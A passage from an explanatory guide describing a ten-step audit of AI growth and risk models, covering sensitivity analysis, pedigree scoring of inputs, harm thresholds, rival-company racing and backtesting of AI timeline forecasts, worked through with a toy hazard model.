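The auditor first writes down who will use the model, what they are choosing between, and which result would change their choice. If nobody can name such a result, the model fails the audit and there is little point in continuing. This step takes one meeting with the model's users.

Robust decision making, which RAND researcher Robert Lempert helped develop, also begins with the decision. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Analysts instead run a proposed plan through thousands or millions of plausible futures, then use statistics to find what distinguishes the futures in which the plan fails (Scientia, *Dr Robert Lempert*).

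Suppose the government will accept at most a 12 percent chance of losing everything within 20 years. If the technology carries a constant yearly hazard, licensing it breaks this limit whenever the hazard is above about 0.64 percent, however fast the economy grows. Economists' main dispute about AI, which is how much it will raise growth, then doesn't affect the decision. A government that maximised expected output would instead license the technology even at a hazard of 7 percent a year, which gives a 77 percent chance of losing everything within 20 years.

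*Sustainable decision making in climate change adaptation* points out that variants of robust decision making measure robustness in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Robust decision making also finds only the failures that the underlying model can produce, so an auditor should check the model's structure before running it a million times.

### Step 2: List the assumptions

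An auditor lists every parameter value, equation, omission and reporting choice that affects the model's result. The toy model's parameters are growth rates and a time span. Its one equation makes growth compound without interruption, it omits every kind of harm, and its headline result is a single number. A long list is normal, but a major assumption that the modellers did not know they had made is a warning sign.

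*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) calls this "assumption hunting" and makes it one of seven rules for sensitivity auditing. The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, and the paper warns that modellers can use mathematics the same way. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules as a checklist that the European Commission recommends. Besides hunting for assumptions, an auditor looks for mathematics used to impress, understated or overstated uncertainty, and sensitive assumptions that a critic would find. The auditor also asks whether outsiders can inspect the model, whether it answers the right question and whether its makers tested it thoroughly.

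In one such search, reviewers examined a public health institute's calculation that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. They found 35 assumptions, not all of which the report had stated. The most important was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The ministry had asked the institute to assume this, but anyone who saw only the final figure would take the causal link as a finding. Many of the worst problems were in numbers the institute had taken from other fields, rather than in its own model.

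The next task is to grade the numbers. The NUSAP system describes each one by its numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the ordinary margin of error, and assessment is a verbal judgement such as "optimistic". Pedigree records how somebody arrived at the number. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, publishes a version that scores pedigree from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria and divides the total by the maximum of 16. The scores below are illustrative, because a real exercise needs a panel.

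| Number | Measures the right thing | Data | Method | Independent check | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling of the time horizon | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| GATE's assumption that AI can already do 10 percent of tasks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gan's productivity of safety research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

The second row scores low partly because the economist Seth Benzell, who commented on GATE while Epoch AI was building it, said he had "no idea" where the 10 percent came from (in his podcast episode with Fradkin, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*). But a weak number does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. Gan's figure is more worrying because the estimated benefit of a pause depends heavily on it.

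*Uncertainty management in complex models* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2002) combined strength and sensitivity in this way for TIMER, the energy part of a climate IAM that contributed to the IPCC's emission scenarios. TIMER has 300 inputs, and projected emissions were sensitive to about a third of them. Nineteen experts then spent two days grading 39 inputs. Three came close to the "danger zone", the researchers' term for inputs that are both weak and influential. One of the three described how economies shift between industries, which strongly affects energy use but has little theory or data behind it.

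That is reasonable for a model that governments rely on, but most average scores fell between 0.3 and 0.6, too close together to rank the inputs well. Experts who discussed an input together also agreed with each other more than with the other groups, so some of the agreement probably came from the discussion. The system can grade assumptions as well as parameters, as Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) report in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment*, but it can't grade an omission that nobody has noticed.

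### Step 3: Push the harm to its maximum

An auditor can set every harmful input to its worst value and see whether the model can produce a lasting collapse. A model can fail this test because it has no harmful inputs, because its economy recovers from anything, as DICE's did from the loss of 98 percent of output, or because the program stops with an error.

The toy model has no such input, so it fails. Adding a 1 percent yearly hazard of losing everything repairs it. The chance of surviving all 20 years is

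$$0.99^{20} = 0.82$$

and at a hazard of 100 percent, output now falls to zero. With the 1 percent hazard, expected output is still 5.5 times the starting level. Nobody would ever live in an economy of that size, since 5.5 is the average of an 82 percent chance of 6.7 and an 18 percent chance of nothing. An auditor should therefore look at the probability of collapse separately from the average.

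Growth rates can also hide a collapse. Benzell joked that the easiest way to achieve GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth for 2027 would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026. A chart of the level of output would show that destruction, even though the 2027 growth rate would not.

This test takes minutes if the model already has a term for harm. Most AI growth models lack one, so the modeller has to write new code and choose a hazard rate that nobody can measure. A model that passes allows for a collapse but may still give it the wrong probability.

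### Step 4: Remove any remedy that nobody has demonstrated

An auditor can identify every technology or institution that the good outcome depends on, then rerun the model with each one removed in turn. The model fails the audit if a removal changes its recommendation and the published result did not mention the technology or institution removed.

Suppose that automated alignment research cuts the toy model's hazard by 90 percent from year 10. The chance of losing everything falls from 18.2 to 10.5 percent, which is within the government's limit of 12. If the remedy has only an even chance of working, the risk is 14.3 percent, which is over the limit. The government would have to be about 80 percent sure that the remedy would work before licensing the technology. A remedy that is certain to work but arrives in year 15 leaves a 14.4 percent risk, about the same as one that arrives in year 10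 with an even chance of working.

Rerunning the model without the remedy is easy when a separate setting turns the remedy off. It takes more work when the modeller built the remedy into the definition of the target, as with carbon budgets that let emissions overshoot. The auditor should publish the results with and without the remedy, because some unproven technologies do succeed, as solar power did.

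### Step 5: Replace a smooth curve with a threshold

An auditor can keep the model's total harm the same but concentrate some of it at one point. If the recommended policy changes, the recommendation depends on the assumption that harm follows a smooth curve.

If a one-off hazard of 20 percent is added to the toy model when output passes three times its starting level, in year 12, the chance of surviving 20 years without a remedy falls to 65 percent. A constant hazard of 2.1 percent a year would give the same result, so a reader who saw only the final figure could not tell which had been assumed, though the two support different policies. With the threshold, a government that stopped in year 11 would have run a 10.5 percent risk, which is within its limit, and output would have grown 2.9 times. With the constant hazard, it would already have run a 21 percent risk. This comparison assumes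 that the government knows where the threshold is and that the danger ends when it stops, and neither is likely to be quite true of AI.

The 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues describes how assuming that rock was uniform misled a large modelling project. The American government was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a possible store for radioactive waste. Its safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which implied that water moved at about 3 metres a year. A model with cracks and faults would have been more realistic. Testing every value in the assumed range would not have revealed the error, because a sensitivity analysis only measures how a parameter behaves in the model's equations.

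A threshold usually needs new code, and its position is a guess. Trying several positions is better than defending one.

### Step 6: Widen the tails and link the uncertainties

Modellers often test a result by changing one input at a time, which can miss a catastrophe that requires two failures at once. Suppose disaster requires both a badly misaligned AI and a failed monitoring system, and the standard run has neither. Changing either input alone never produces the disaster, so every test ends safely.

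Global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws values for all of them at random and runs the model, then repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the output is. To find out how much of this comes from a single input $X_i$, the analyst calculates

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

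where $Y$ is the output. This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of $X_i$. When the inputs are independent and the shares add up to less than 1, the rest comes from interactions between them.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show the weakness of one-at-a-time testing. If a model has ten inputs, all their possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre keeps every test inside a sphere that fills a quarter of one percent of the cube. For the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, the same calculation gives about 2 parts in $10^{16}$. These figures slightly exaggerate the disadvantage of one-at-a-time testing, since any method with a practical number of runs leaves most of such a space empty. But one-at-a-time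 tests never reach the corners, where several inputs are extreme together and many disasters occur.

In one review of 280 highly cited papers, 41 percent used a global method, which varies many inputs together, and 34 percent changed one input at a time. The reasons for changing one at a time were partly practical. Models crash more often when many inputs change, although these crashes usefully reveal bugs. A global analysis can also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

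*Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the 2007 version of DICE. Nordhaus had picked eight important inputs and ranked them by changing one at a time. With the same eight inputs and Nordhaus's probability distributions, interactions between pairs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions in 2105. For example, the damage coefficient's effect on emissions depended on how strongly the climate responded to carbon dioxide. DICE has 51 inputs, and *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* warns against letting experts decide in advance which of them to test.

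The number of model runs needed depends on the algorithm. For $n$ inputs and a sample of $N$ runs, a direct calculation needs $Nn^2$ runs, which is 2.6 million for DICE's 51 inputs and a sample of 1,000. Better algorithms need $N(n+2)$, or 53,000, and the one that Anderson and colleagues used needs only the original 1,000. A spreadsheet can do that many runs quickly, but GATE takes longer because it has to search for an optimal plan in every run.

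The auditor must also decide which inputs are correlated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that estimated how often two borrowers would default together. The estimate came from a short period of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare, so the formula became useless when prices fell.

The toy model shows the same problem. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent a year, it still averages 1 percent, but the chance of losing everything without a remedy falls from 18.2 to 17.2 percent, because an economy that has already collapsed can't collapse again. So widening a range doesn't always make a forecast more alarming. A remedy with an even chance of working lowers the chance of losing everything to 13.7 percent if its success doesn't depend on the size of the hazard. If it works only when the hazard is low, because AI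 can solve only the easy alignment problems, the chance is 16.3 percent. The remedy works half the time in both cases, but in the second it reduces the risk by only a quarter as much.

Ranges can also be too wide. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that people sometimes inflate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, and a company could do the same with AI risk by insisting that nobody can say anything about it.

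### Step 7: Replace the cooperative planner with rivals

If a single planner makes every decision in the model, split the planner into companies or countries with their own interests. The model fails this check if its good outcome requires any of them to act against their interests and nothing in the model makes them do so.

Suppose two companies develop the toy technology, and each can be careful or race. The yearly hazard is 0.2 percent if both are careful, 0.6 percent if one races and 1 percent if both race. A company that races against a careful rival wins 80 percent of the market; otherwise the two companies split it equally. Each company tries to maximize its market share multiplied by the chance of survival.

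| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Company races | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, and the chance of losing everything is 18.2 percent. A planner would have made both careful, which would have lowered that chance to 3.9 percent. The companies would also have preferred this, since each gets 0.41 when both race and would get 0.48 if both were careful.

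Rivalry does not always lead to a race. If racing won only 53 percent of the market, both companies would do better by being careful. An auditor who replaces a planner with rivals has therefore added an assumption about what winning is worth, and should vary that assumption too. This takes an afternoon with two players, but it is a research project with several companies, two governments and secret information, and the answer may depend on details that nobody outside the companies knows.

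### Step 8: Backtest

An auditor can compare old forecasts with what happened, starting with the inputs because they can be checked sooner. For AI, the record consists mostly of revised forecasts. The dates below refer to somewhat different milestones, from AI that can write all of a company's code to AI that outperforms people at every task.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
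| Hans Moravec | 2010 (made in 1988) | 2040 (made in 1999) |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2052 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Tom Davidson's model | About 2040 (2023) | Late 2020s or early 2030s, with newer data |
| AI 2027's forecasters | 2027 to 2028 (April 2025) | 2032 (December 2025) |

Of these dates, only 2010 has passed, and Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers with the brain, was wrong about it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still considers the record of such comparisons surprisingly good, partly because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Their prediction may turn out to be right, but crediting the method before then is generous, and Moravec's two answers show how much freedom it leaves the forecaster.

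The clearest example is Davidson's model, whose forecast date moved about a decade earlier because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. (Shah and colleagues give his original median as 2043, so the size of the change depends on which figure one uses.) The model's inputs failed a backtest, and the error made the forecast too reassuring. The equation that converts computing power into automated tasks remains untested, since nobody has yet seen an economy in which AI does everything.

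GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 will be easier to score. World output normally grows by about 3 percent a year, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of GATE's figure at around one in a thousand. Part of the model's path has already failed to happen, because its planner invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025 and so has chips in 2027 that nobody bought in the real economy. Epoch AI can fairly reply that GATE's outputs are conditional and that the condition did not hold, but then neither a hit nor a miss in 2027 would test the equations. An auditor should first check whether the conditions of such a forecast held, and record it as untested if they did not.

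The AI 2027 forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Their rebuilt model of December 2025 predicted the automation of coding three to five years later than before, mostly because they had changed how it represented AI's contribution to research. Their 2026 updates moved the dates earlier again. Although neither revision was a backtest, the first shows how much the choice of equations matters. If new equations can move a date by up to five years with little new evidence, a range that comes only from varying the parameters is too narrow. The forecasters have also compared their scenario with events and found that AI progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described. This comparison is a better test than the revisions because they wrote down dated predictions before the outcome was known.

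Apart from the December 2025 revision, revisions since 2020 have mostly made dates earlier. This is some evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI, but it is weaker than it looks because they use the same data and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and want independent institutions to routinely compare models with outcomes.

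Forecasts of harm are much harder to test. In the toy model, the chance of ten years without disaster is 90 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a year and 60 percent if it is 5 percent. Ten such years would therefore be only one and a half times as likely under the lower hazard, so they would be weak evidence for a decision that depends on which hazard is right.

Backtesting takes much less work if the modeller saved a dated copy of the program and its inputs, because nobody has to reconstruct them later. A backtest should also compare the model with a crude rule. In the IMF's backtest of damage functions, simply correcting for the forecasters' average optimism worked better than any of the functions.

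### Step 9: Look for assumptions that exaggerate the danger

The auditor then repeats the search in the other direction, setting every harmful input to its lowest plausible value and checking whether the model can produce a safe outcome. A model that can't produce one is as useless as a model that can't produce a collapse. The time-horizon curve that titotal criticised had a related fault, since it reached infinity on the same day however weak the AI was at the start.

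The toy model contains several assumptions of this kind. Its hazard never falls unless a specific remedy arrives. If the danger ended after ten years because people learned from experience, the chance of losing everything would be 9.6 percent, within the government's limit. The threshold may count some danger twice if whoever estimated the 1 percent hazard already had thresholds in mind. The model also assumes that a world without the technology has no hazard. If pandemics or wars carried a hazard of 0.2 percent a year that the technology would remove, refusing the licence would carry its own 3.9 percent chance of disaster.

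Alarming estimates need the same simple checks as reassuring ones. Saltelli and colleagues retell a dispute over a model that estimated 250,000 deaths from AIDS in South Africa in 1999. Only 375,000 people died there that year of all causes, so the estimate implied that AIDS caused two-thirds of all deaths. Later models gave 143,000 and then 92,000. AIDS deaths are hard to count, because the disease kills by leaving people vulnerable to other infections, and even the lowest figure was a catastrophe. But comparing the first estimate with total deaths would have taken a few minutes. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that people were less inclined to check because the prospect of a global disaster had drawn attention and funding. AI risk also attracts attention and funding, which could have the same effect.

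This step, done properly, takes about as much work as all the earlier ones combined. The best person for it is someone who expects the model to be too pessimistic, since people are better at finding assumptions they dislike. Sensitivity auditing goes further by including people from other disciplines, journalists and affected citizens. They are slower than specialists and need the model explained to them, but they are more likely to question what everyone in the field takes for granted.

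### Step 10: Publish the result beside the headline number

The toy model's headline result was that output would grow to 6.7 times its starting level. An honest report of that result would include this table next to it.

| Assumption | Chance of losing everything | Expected output | Within the 12 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0% | 6.7 | Yes |
| 1 percent yearly hazard | 18.2% | 5.5 | No |
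| Same, with a certain remedy from year 10 | 10.5% | 6.0 | Yes |
| Same, with an even chance that the remedy works | 14.3% | 5.8 | No |
| Hazard and threshold, no remedy | 34.6% | 4.4 | No |
| Hazard ends after year 10 | 9.6% | 6.1 | Yes |

In every row, expected output is far above 1.5, the level in the world without the technology, so a chart of expected output would make a licence look right in every case. The decision depends on the remedy, the threshold and how long the danger lasts, and the original model included none of these.

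The table should not suggest more precision than the inputs allow. Lo Piano and colleagues criticise a study for projecting a 438-million-hectare reduction in the world's farmland by 2050 when estimates of the present area are uncertain by about 20 percent. Decimal places help readers check the arithmetic in a toy model, but a real audit would round the second column to the nearest 5 or 10 percent.

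Publishing what would change the conclusion also helps. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. A government that had planned around a late date would then know when to stop relying on it.

Printing a table of a model's assumptions takes almost no effort, but it can have severe consequences for the modeller. When researchers listed the 30 steps and assumptions in a calculation of the cost of a large nuclear accident, many of the people they consulted found the assumptions implausible or contentious and rejected the model as a guide to policy. Modellers who depend on their model's reputation have good reason to avoid such a rejection, so somebody else should pay for the audit and decide what to publish.
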